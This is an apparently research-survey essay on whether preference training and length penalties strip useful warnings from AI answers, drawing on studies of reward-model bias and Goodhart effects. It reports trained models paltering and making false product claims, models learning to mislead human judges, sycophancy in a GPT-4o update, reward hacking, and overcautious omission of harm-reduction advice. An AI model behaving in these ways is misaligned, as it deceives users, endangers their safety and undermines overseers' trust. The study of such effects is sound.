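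If only a few people voted on the bleach answers, the one with the warning could lose by chance, which would be regressional Goodhart. But a stable majority against the warning isn't noise, because the error is always in the same direction. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to correct, since we can use Bayesian statistics to work out how much to discount a high score. Discounting the scores of both bleach answers by a quarter would still leave the one without the warning ahead.

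In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases in which longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. This type describes competition for space quite well, because the safety advice suffers only when answers become too direct. It doesn't describe a direct vote against the warning, since the policy can drop the line about ammonia without writing anything unusual.

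Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Experts may write with fewer caveats because they know more, and annotators may come to treat a lack of caveats as a sign of knowledge. Training could then remove the caveats without adding any knowledge. The warning example fits this pattern if annotators reject the warning for that reason, but not if they find the extra line tedious, because removing it does save them the effort of reading it.

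The adversarial type of Goodhart's law requires an agent that games the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but expected that later systems might manage it. A policy can lose the warning without this ability, because training makes answers that omit the warning more probable even if the policy has no representation of annotators or their weaknesses.

The classification works best for a proxy that tracks the goal at first and stops doing so under optimisation pressure. Perceived quality may track actual quality well across most answers but be wrong about one kind of sentence from the start.

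### When rare errors defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty can fail much worse than it did in the experiments with gold models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the severity depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed in this sense, while height is light-tailed because nobody is ten times as tall as average.

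If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can earn an average reward as high as we like with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. It writes almost exactly what the reference policy would, but very occasionally gives an answer with a huge score. To raise the average by about 1, it can give an answer worth 1,000 once in every 1,000 times. The divergence this costs is roughly

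0.001 × log(0.001 / q)

where q is the probability that the reference policy gives an answer scoring that high. If the tail falls as one over the cube of the score, q is one in a billion and the cost is about 0.01. With answers worth a million, given once in a million times, the cost drops to about 0.00003. If the tail falls exponentially instead, q is so small that the cost stays close to 1 however large the score is. When the huge scores come from errors, the policy's average quality can be no better than the reference policy's.

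Such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also tests two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A search for text that the larger model overrated found nothing extreme. A policy that gave the search's best result 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. This is reassuring, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

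Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise average quality indefinitely. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. The paper favours the explanation that the errors weren't independent of quality.

A reward model's errors can distort selection even if they average out to zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the paper, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model scores very good answers accurately but occasionally gives middling ones far too high a score. As the selection threshold rises, middling answers come to make up nearly all of those that pass.

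In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They ask how selective one can safely be when using a proxy with a given correlation with the goal. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, a correlation of 0.99 can justify selecting the top 14% but not a smaller group, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve, their approximation for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one in 50 billion.

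Those figures still assume independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection by the proxy becomes extreme |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy remains informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy stops distinguishing between top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
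| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

In one example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. This leads to the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far lowers the goal, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The relationship between errors and quality can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

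When quality and error both follow bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi find a benign outcome. If we select only answers whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, their average quality is about

m × (V + C) / (V + E + 2C)

where V is the variance of quality, E is the variance of the error, and C is the covariance, which is negative if better answers tend to have more negative errors. With C at zero, this is the variance ratio from regressional Goodhart again. The result assumes that quality varies more than the error does. Without that condition, the fraction can be negative. If V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, it equals −0.25, so selecting for higher scores makes the answers worse even though neither tail is heavy.

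Annotators' errors would have to be very large to produce a negative fraction for whole answers, but perhaps not for a single sentence. In the invented figures, one annotator thinks that only one asker in 200 needs the bleach warning. The warning improves the answer by 4.05 units, but this annotator rates the answer about 0.5 units worse with it. The error of about −4.5 units slightly more than cancels the benefit, which is enough for training to remove the warning.

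## Do annotators and reward models favour short answers or long ones?

Most of the evidence shows a preference for long answers, unlike the bleach example, where the shorter answer wins. Annotators tend to choose the longer of two answers, so reward models learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then makes models wordier. This preference alone would rarely remove a warning, but developers have spent several years correcting for it, and their corrections favour shorter answers.

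### From a slight preference to much longer answers

In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons.

| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Longer answer preferred | Average length before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 100 tokens | 230 tokens |
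| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 203 tokens | 257 tokens |
| RLCD | A model told to write one good and one bad answer | 63.1% | 59 tokens | 94 tokens |

The WebGPT majority for the longer answer is almost the same size as the invented 55% majority against the bleach warning, and training more than doubled the length of the answers. This happened partly because training amplified the majority, and partly because the reward models relied on length more than the votes justified. When a reward model was confidently wrong about a pair, it had nearly always given the longer answer the higher score.

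Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the gain in reward came from length by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing scores before and after training within each range. If training had mainly improved the writing, answers of the same length should have scored much higher than before. Gains within ranges made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 15%, 19% and 57%. They conclude that length explains about 70% to 90% of the improvement on WebGPT and RLCD, and about 40% on Stack.

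In one experiment, models trained with a reward that measured only length showed most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had achieved. The judges were language models standing in for people, so they may have favoured length as the reward models did. Longer answers can also be better, and we can't tell from the experiment how often they were.

DPO also tends to make answers longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used it to train a small model on HH-RLHF, where preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either, and they grew longer as the KL penalty got weaker.

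Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that people and GPT-4 both favour lists and bold text as well as length, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. A small amount of training data can create such a bias. After the researchers removed every comparison containing a list from a training set, the resulting reward model chose the version with a list over an otherwise identical answer 51% of the time. Adding comparisons in which the list won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of comparisons favouring bold text raised bold text's win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

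Their dataset held about 71,600 comparisons before filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500. A reward model could plausibly learn to penalise warnings in the same way, though it would probably need more examples, because warnings are worded in many ways while bold text always looks the same.

### Newer reward models, other tasks

Some recent reward models are biased towards short answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that judged only correctness would prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models did so less often,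 because they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The developers of the newer models selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. It is reasonable to mark an answer down for 300 words of padding, but not so far that a wrong answer scores higher. The test shows that a current reward model may score an answer lower for being long, though not how a single useful sentence would affect the score.

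AI judges also seem to disagree with human judges about length less than GPT-4 once did. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about code, AI judges' scores rose slightly relative to human scores as answers got longer, but length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the gap.

How much length matters to people depends on the task. The annotators of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had to give a reason for each choice, and their reasons mentioned length or detail in 31.3% of general comparisons and 38.0% of those about code. Some wanted more and others wanted less. The figure for code is probably higher because the instructions told annotators to check whether an answer had enough explanatory comments. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that quality in law often depends on edge cases and attention to detail. Covering these may take more words.

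Experts in a hurry may prefer short answers. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (Abbas, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites clinicians who found a small medical model's explanations too long to use at the bedside, although its diagnoses matched or beat those of specialists.

A preference for long answers doesn't guarantee that warnings survive either, because an answer can add explanation and still leave out the crucial warning. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined comparisons of answers to clinical cases and found that the answers judges preferred were systematically longer but tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Longer case descriptions led to many more failures of accuracy and harmlessness, yet the models hardly ever referred the case onwards or declined to decide.

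### How developers push towards brevity

The most direct correction is to subtract something from the reward for every token. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, do this with

corrected reward = reward − ω × number of tokens

where the developer chooses ω. They list several alternatives, such as dividing the reward by length, training a separate part of the reward model to absorb the effect of length, or instructing the model to prefer concise answers. Benchmarks can add to the pressure, as HealthBench Professional does with its length deduction. Park and colleagues report that the best open models of the time could match closed ones on a popular chat benchmark but fell well behind once the scores allowed for length. Cost is another reason, since every extra token takes computing time.

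By the usual measures, these corrections work. Park and colleagues found that a length penalty let them weaken the KL penalty without getting longer answers. The win rate improved by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on summaries, compared with models whose answers were kept equally short by a strong KL penalty. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour length, so the real improvement may have been larger. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, rescaling the reward cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated judges still chose them over the longer ones 49% of the time. However, the judges might not have penalised an answer for omitting useful advice, such as a warning about ammonia.

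### What a penalty per word does to the bleach warning

With a penalty of α per word, the length cost comes off the reward in the formula for the best policy, as Park and colleagues show for tokens. For the two bleach answers, the odds of the warning become

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B − 12α)/β)

because the warning is 12 words long. Suppose that this time 55% of annotators prefer the answer with the warning, which gives it a lead of 0.20. A penalty of 0.02 per word costs it 0.24, so it is now slightly behind.

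The next table shows how often a 12-word addition appears after training at β = 0.1 if 80% of the reference policy's answers contained it.

| Penalty per word | Annotators evenly split | 55% want it | 75% want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 27% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 6.9% | 99.8% |

The calculation is the same for any 12 words. "That's a great question, and I'm happy to help you with it" is also 12 words long, and if 55% of annotators liked it, the penalty would treat it exactly like the warning. Training can remove the pleasantry and keep the warning only if the reward scores them differently. If 75% of annotators want the warning and they are evenly split over the pleasantry, a penalty of 0.05 removes the pleasantry from 99% of answers and leaves the warning in nearly all of them. For dialogue, Park and colleagues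 used penalties of 0.005 and 0.01 per token. Penalties of that size don't remove a popular line, but they make a line that annotators feel neutral about less common.

A per-word penalty can correct a reward model's bias towards long answers. If the model mistakenly adds 0.02 for every word, subtracting 0.02 per word restores the preference that annotators expressed. A small penalty also roughly accounts for the time it takes to read each word. But the correction is right only if the reward model's error is the same for every kind of sentence. A reward model might overrate long introductions and numbered lists but not short warnings, and the penalty would then make the warnings score too low. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with several such biases separately, including paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. It still measures length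 by counting characters, so a warning and a pleasantry of the same length are treated alike on that measure.

A length penalty can also change a model's answers in unintended ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without one. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so preference training alone didn't cause these changes. The result held across four training runs at each setting.

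One possible explanation is that hedges use up tokens but add little reward. Fein and colleagues had tested the same reward model and four others, and found that all five gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general mechanism as pressure moving from one flaw to another. Features that a reward model overvalues tend to occur together, so penalising one leads the policy to exploit the rest.

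They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere or goes too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in what the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published works on correcting preference training and found none that reported enough evidence to tell which kind of correction had been made. A developer checking whether a length penalty had removed the bleach warning would have to read the trained model's answers about mould.

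### What happens to the content of shorter answers

Developers can also ask for brevity in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 17 models, using questions that included false premises, some taken from satirical websites. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a model needs a longer answer to explain why a claim is false. Newer models may do better than these 2025 models.

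In April 2026, Anthropic added a brevity instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make its Opus 4.7 model less wordy. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic withdrew it after four days and says that, in combination with other changes to the prompt, it hurt coding quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but broader tests during the investigation found a 3% drop in quality. Tests of everyday advice could easily miss the loss of a warning, since the initial tests missed this decline even though mistakes in code are fairly easy to detect.

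*BenchOverflow* (2026) found a similar trade-off with prompts designed to provoke very long outputs. A general reminder to be concise made length easier to control, but fewer answers were fully correct.

Other experiments favour brevity. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 31 models 1,485 standard test problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. On those problems, asking for brief answers (under 50 words for mathematics, under 10 for reading comprehension) raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

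The gain is large partly because Hakim chose 115 problems on which large models had done unusually badly. This left a lot of room for improvement, and any change of prompt might have produced some of the gain. Even if the whole gain is real and brevity does no harm elsewhere, it would raise accuracy on the full set by only about two points. Brief answers did not close the gap on BoolQ, a reading test that requires models to combine information from several sentences. Asking for the answer alone lowered accuracy in both groups, so Hakim concludes that some reasoning helps.

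In their clinical study, Abbas and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 worked medical cases. They added a term that made the model more likely to stop once an answer passed 64 tokens, and varied the term's strength. This was supervised training on example answers, without preferences. They measured answer length on one set of questions and accuracy on a separate multiple-choice set.

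| Weight on stopping | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 tokens | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 70 tokens | 44.0% |
| 0.5 | 66 tokens | 31.9% |
| 1 | 65 tokens | 4.6% |

A light penalty appeared to help, but a heavy one made the model useless. At the highest weight, most responses were one or two tokens long and accuracy was far below chance. Average length fell by less than five tokens between the best setting and the worst, so monitoring it would have given almost no warning of the failure.

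The benefit of the light penalty is less certain. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 3.2 points could be chance, and Abbas and colleagues trained each version only once. The model without the penalty also seems to have reached the 256-token limit on nearly every answer. In their example of a woman 32 weeks pregnant with painful bleeding, it was still going through possible causes when it reached the limit, while the lightly penalised model named placental abruption in 68 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the penalised model finishing its answers within the limit.

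In this study and Hakim's, the shortened text included the model's reasoning. A model that works out a diagnosis as it writes can become less accurate if it has less room to reason, or more accurate if it stops repeating the same reasoning. Many current models do most of their reasoning in a separate passage before the answer, so a developer can shorten either one without shortening the other. The Claude Code instruction limited both the text between steps and the final response, so it is hard to know which limit caused the harm.

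Accuracy scores also don't measure whether an answer keeps useful advice. A multiple-choice test gives full marks for a single correct letter, and an answer about mould that gave the right bleach dilution in 20 words would count as accurate with or without the line about ammonia. *Phare* has a section closer to the bleach case, in which users enthusiastically describe risky behaviour, such as eating less than 1,000 calories a day. A model can pass by mentioning the danger or suggesting professional help. But Le Jeune and colleagues applied their brevity instructions to the factual questions, not to that section.

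## Has preference training been seen to remove useful content from real models?

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would be to train a model on comparisons in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, and count the useful warnings in its answers before and after. Lamparth and colleagues came close when they trained a model with and without a length penalty, but they measured confidence and accuracy, not lost advice. Relabelling LMArena votes changed a reward model, not a chatbot, and the tests of concise prompts involved no training. The best of the remaining evidence shows preference training changing some other kind of useful content. The rest shows that useful content is missing, but we don't know why.

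### Bad news in a simulated shop

The closest evidence comes from a simulated online shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to advise customers choosing between three products. The assistant had a table of every product's features. Customers could see at most the prices, and had to ask about any other feature they needed, such as 8K resolution in a television. A larger Llama model played the customers, talking to the assistant, deciding what to buy and choosing which of two conversations it preferred. The training data contained 10,000 of these comparisons, all made before the customer found out whether the product was suitable.

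Liang and colleagues scored each decision to measure how well customers really did. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the price of the cheapest suitable one. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose but this score fell, eventually below zero, which means that on average customers would have done better to buy nothing.

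The researchers then recruited 200 people, half of whom used an assistant trained in this way. That half rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average right after deciding what to buy. Once they learned whether their product met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and they chose to return 64% of purchases, which the researchers counted as regret. The other half used an assistant trained on judgements that the simulated customers made after seeing a simulated outcome. Its average rating was 3.69 before buyers learned how their purchase had turned out and 3.71 after. Both assistants began as the same Llama model, so the difference very probably comes from what the simulated customers knew when they gave their feedback.

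In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what had changed in the answers. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied what the assistant's table listed for the required feature. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Assistant's information | What the answer claimed | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
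| Feature is missing | It is missing | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Feature is missing | The product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Feature is not specified | Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature is not specified | The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |

So training removed correct and useful content. The share of answers that told the customer the feature was missing fell from about six in ten to about one in four, and for the smaller model it fell from 41.5% to 23.6%. But most of the answers that no longer mentioned the missing feature made a false claim instead, whereas the bleach answer without its warning contains nothing false.

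The models don't seem to have lost the information. Liang and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the product had the feature, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between that probability and the claims made to customers|

The index is 0 if the claims follow the probabilities exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. Similarly, a model might stop adding the ammonia warning to its cleaning advice but still answer correctly when someone asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe together, so a test of chemical knowledge would not detect the loss.

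Paltering, the measure closest to our subject, means misleading someone with true statements while leaving out something important. In the shop, it increased by 57.8%. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one and gave the price of the cheaper, $302. After training, it recommended a third model at $268 that "may meet your requirement", praised it for being bagless, and didn't mention that its filter type was unspecified. It still mentioned the $302 model but no longer said that it had a HEPA filter, even though the new answer was longer, at about 130 words compared with about 100.

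After training, these omissions harmed customers more than claims made without evidence did. In a regression on the purchase scores, paltering (misleading by omission) was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards. For claims made without evidence, the difference hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53.

Liang and colleagues also tested the trained model on 2,400 scenarios in which it played 100 other kinds of assistant, including salespeople and advisers. Paltering also rose in these scenarios, but by only 7.9%, and it rose by 4.1% on political questions. The preference training had covered only shopping, so some of the increase carried over to other subjects.

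The figures for paltering are rough. A language model, o3-mini, judged the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts against those of 1,200 people on 30 answers. People hardly agreed about what counted as paltering (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and o3-mini matched their majority verdict on 70% of the answers. It matched the majority on every answer where at least 80% of people agreed. The results in the table are more reliable, because the judge only had to identify the answer's claim about one feature.

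The same model was compared before and after training, so the training clearly caused these changes. It is less clear how far they extend beyond small models and simulated customers. The motive also differed from that in the bleach example. Customers were happier when they heard good news about a product, whereas an annotator who votes against the bleach warning may simply find the extra line tedious. In both cases, the person judging the answer didn't see the consequences, and Lang and colleagues predicted that training under this condition would favour answers that merely look good.

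An experiment on advice more generally had mixed results. In *AdvisorQA* (2024), training on example answers made models' advice more helpful but also more harmful. Adding preference training with PPO made the advice even more helpful but less safe, while DPO increased helpfulness less and made the advice safer. Human judges thought the two methods had improved the advice equally, but GPT-4 clearly preferred DPO's results. This suggests that the effect on safety depends on the training method as well as the preferences, and that people may not mark down the less safe advice. But *AdvisorQA* measured safety by whether advice was harmful, and an answer that lacks a warning can still count as harmless.

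### A disputed experiment on approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for each of two tasks. One was to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for the chosen answer, and the other was to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests.

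They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
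| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The judges spent about as long on the trained model's answers as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model argued more consistently for wrong options, sometimes inventing statistics or quoting only the parts of the passage that supported its choice. Its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

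In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which casts doubt on whether this experiment shows that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that each of their copies of the trained model chose the same option, A or B, nearly every time. The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

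Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with general preferences. They used a newer Llama model, asked it to reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They also found that the original code cut off about a third of the programming problems.

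The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the paper never mentions the cuts. They re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people, so we don't know how judges would have rated the corrected model. They don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but they object that this experiment can't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

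The corrected experiment shows that training on general preferences can make a model more accurate when the passage contains the answer and the reward model can check it. But safety advice often depends on facts about the user that no annotator has, so the flaw that Chandna and colleagues removed from the experiment is closer to the normal situation for advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

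The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had reached all users by 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

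OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven contributor.

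OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had used as a reward. A model trained to get more approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI's safety evaluations might not have caught a lost bleach warning either. Those that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

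People who use ChatGPT for their own problems have more at stake than paid annotators, but they too usually rate an answer before they know how the advice turned out. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but consider it importantly different from training on annotators' judgements. The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence of what immediate approval can reward and how a developer can miss it. However, the case concerned agreeableness, not brevity, and OpenAI did not report how many warnings or other pieces of advice were lost from the answers.

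### Do vanishing disclaimers mean vanishing advice?

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) directly compares safety messages in chatbots from different years. In early 2025, the researchers asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. They based the questions on common internet searches and counted how many answers contained a disclaimer.

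| Year of model | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline is large but less smooth than it looks. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the yearly average weights every model equally, as the averages for 2023 and 2025 imply, the other eight models averaged about 1.3%. So most models had almost stopped giving disclaimers by 2024.

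Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%. Disclaimers for images probably declined too, but by less than the paper reports.

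Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They didn't count "I suggest you consult your physician" or warnings about a particular danger. They regard disclaimers as an essential safeguard because fluent answers can lead people to trust a model too much. That may be right, but "I am an AI, not a doctor" doesn't tell anyone which drugs are dangerous together. Questions about drug safety and interactions are the medical questions most like the bleach one. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers to them, compared with 80.7% for mental health, so there were hardly any disclaimers to lose on drug safety.

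Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't identify the cause, because developers don't publish how they control disclaimers. Preference training may well have contributed, since LMArena's voters dislike disclaimers. But OpenAI had already used preference training on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the trend isn't a comparison between models with and without it. Developers may also have removed disclaimers deliberately, either after complaints about excessive caution or because they had more confidence in newer models. On the images, more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models tend to differ from older ones in both accuracy and use of disclaimers, so this doesn't show that accuracy was the reason.

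*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a more recent study, suggests that models can still give practical advice when they rarely include disclaimers. It examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11% included a disclaimer, but 85% recommended consulting a professional. The use of disclaimers varied greatly between models, with no clear pattern by developer or generation. Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers. The questions differed from those in the earlier study, so these results don't refute the decline that Sharma and colleagues found, but they are evidence against a steady trend across the whole industry.

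The models in *Curbside Chatbots* also adjusted their advice to the person asking. They recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% when a clinician asked about the same case. This is roughly what we'd want under the cost-benefit test, because fewer clinicians need the advice. If preference training had removed everything that sounds cautious, we wouldn't expect this recommendation to remain in nearly all the answers to patients. But it is also one of the most familiar suggestions chatbots make, and a less familiar warning may be easier to lose.

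### What medical answers leave out now

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examines whether answers contain the actions that a patient needs. It uses 100 cases in which doctors had asked a specialist for advice, plus ten variations of each. For every case, specialists rated how appropriate or harmful possible actions would be, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, giving 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions in total. A model could therefore lose credit for recommending something dangerous or for leaving out something necessary.

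The main results come from 2026 tests of 20 language models and four medical tools that look up sources before answering. Following their recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Nearly every system was better at avoiding inappropriate actions than at including all the important ones.

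These omissions resemble a missing bleach warning much more than a missing disclaimer does, because each leaves out something that could prevent serious harm. But Wu and colleagues tested finished systems and didn't compare a model before and after preference training, so the training may have caused many of the omissions, a few or none. The models may instead not have known that an action was necessary, or may have misjudged the case.

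The general-purpose models did better when Wu and colleagues gave them a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations and contained an example. The prompt was about form, so the models had probably left out some advice they were already able to give. Preference training could have discouraged them from including it, or they could have learned from ordinary text how much a short consultation usually covers. The same kind of prompt made the specialised medical tools perform worse, so asking for completeness doesn't always help.

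People also omit useful content. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write management plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The doctors who used the model did better than those who didn't, but they often left out valuable recommendations it had given them. Including those recommendations would have made their plans better than both the ones they wrote and the model's own. Omission is therefore common even among writers who have never been through preference training, so how often a model omits useful content is weak evidence about why it does so.

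*IatroBench* (2026), which scores the harm done by omissions from 0 to 4, found that this harm varied by subject as well as by model. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 on ten time-critical emergencies. On nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer for people who will do it anyway, it averaged 1.8 and once scored the maximum of 4. Claude Opus and DeepSeek averaged about 0.7 on those nine. Many of these scores rest on a single answer, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5.2's omissions were concentrated in the more sensitive subject, and a general preference for short answers should affect emergencies too. The pattern looks more like excessive caution, in which a model withholds practical safety advice because the activity is dangerous.

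## What keeps useful advice in the answer?

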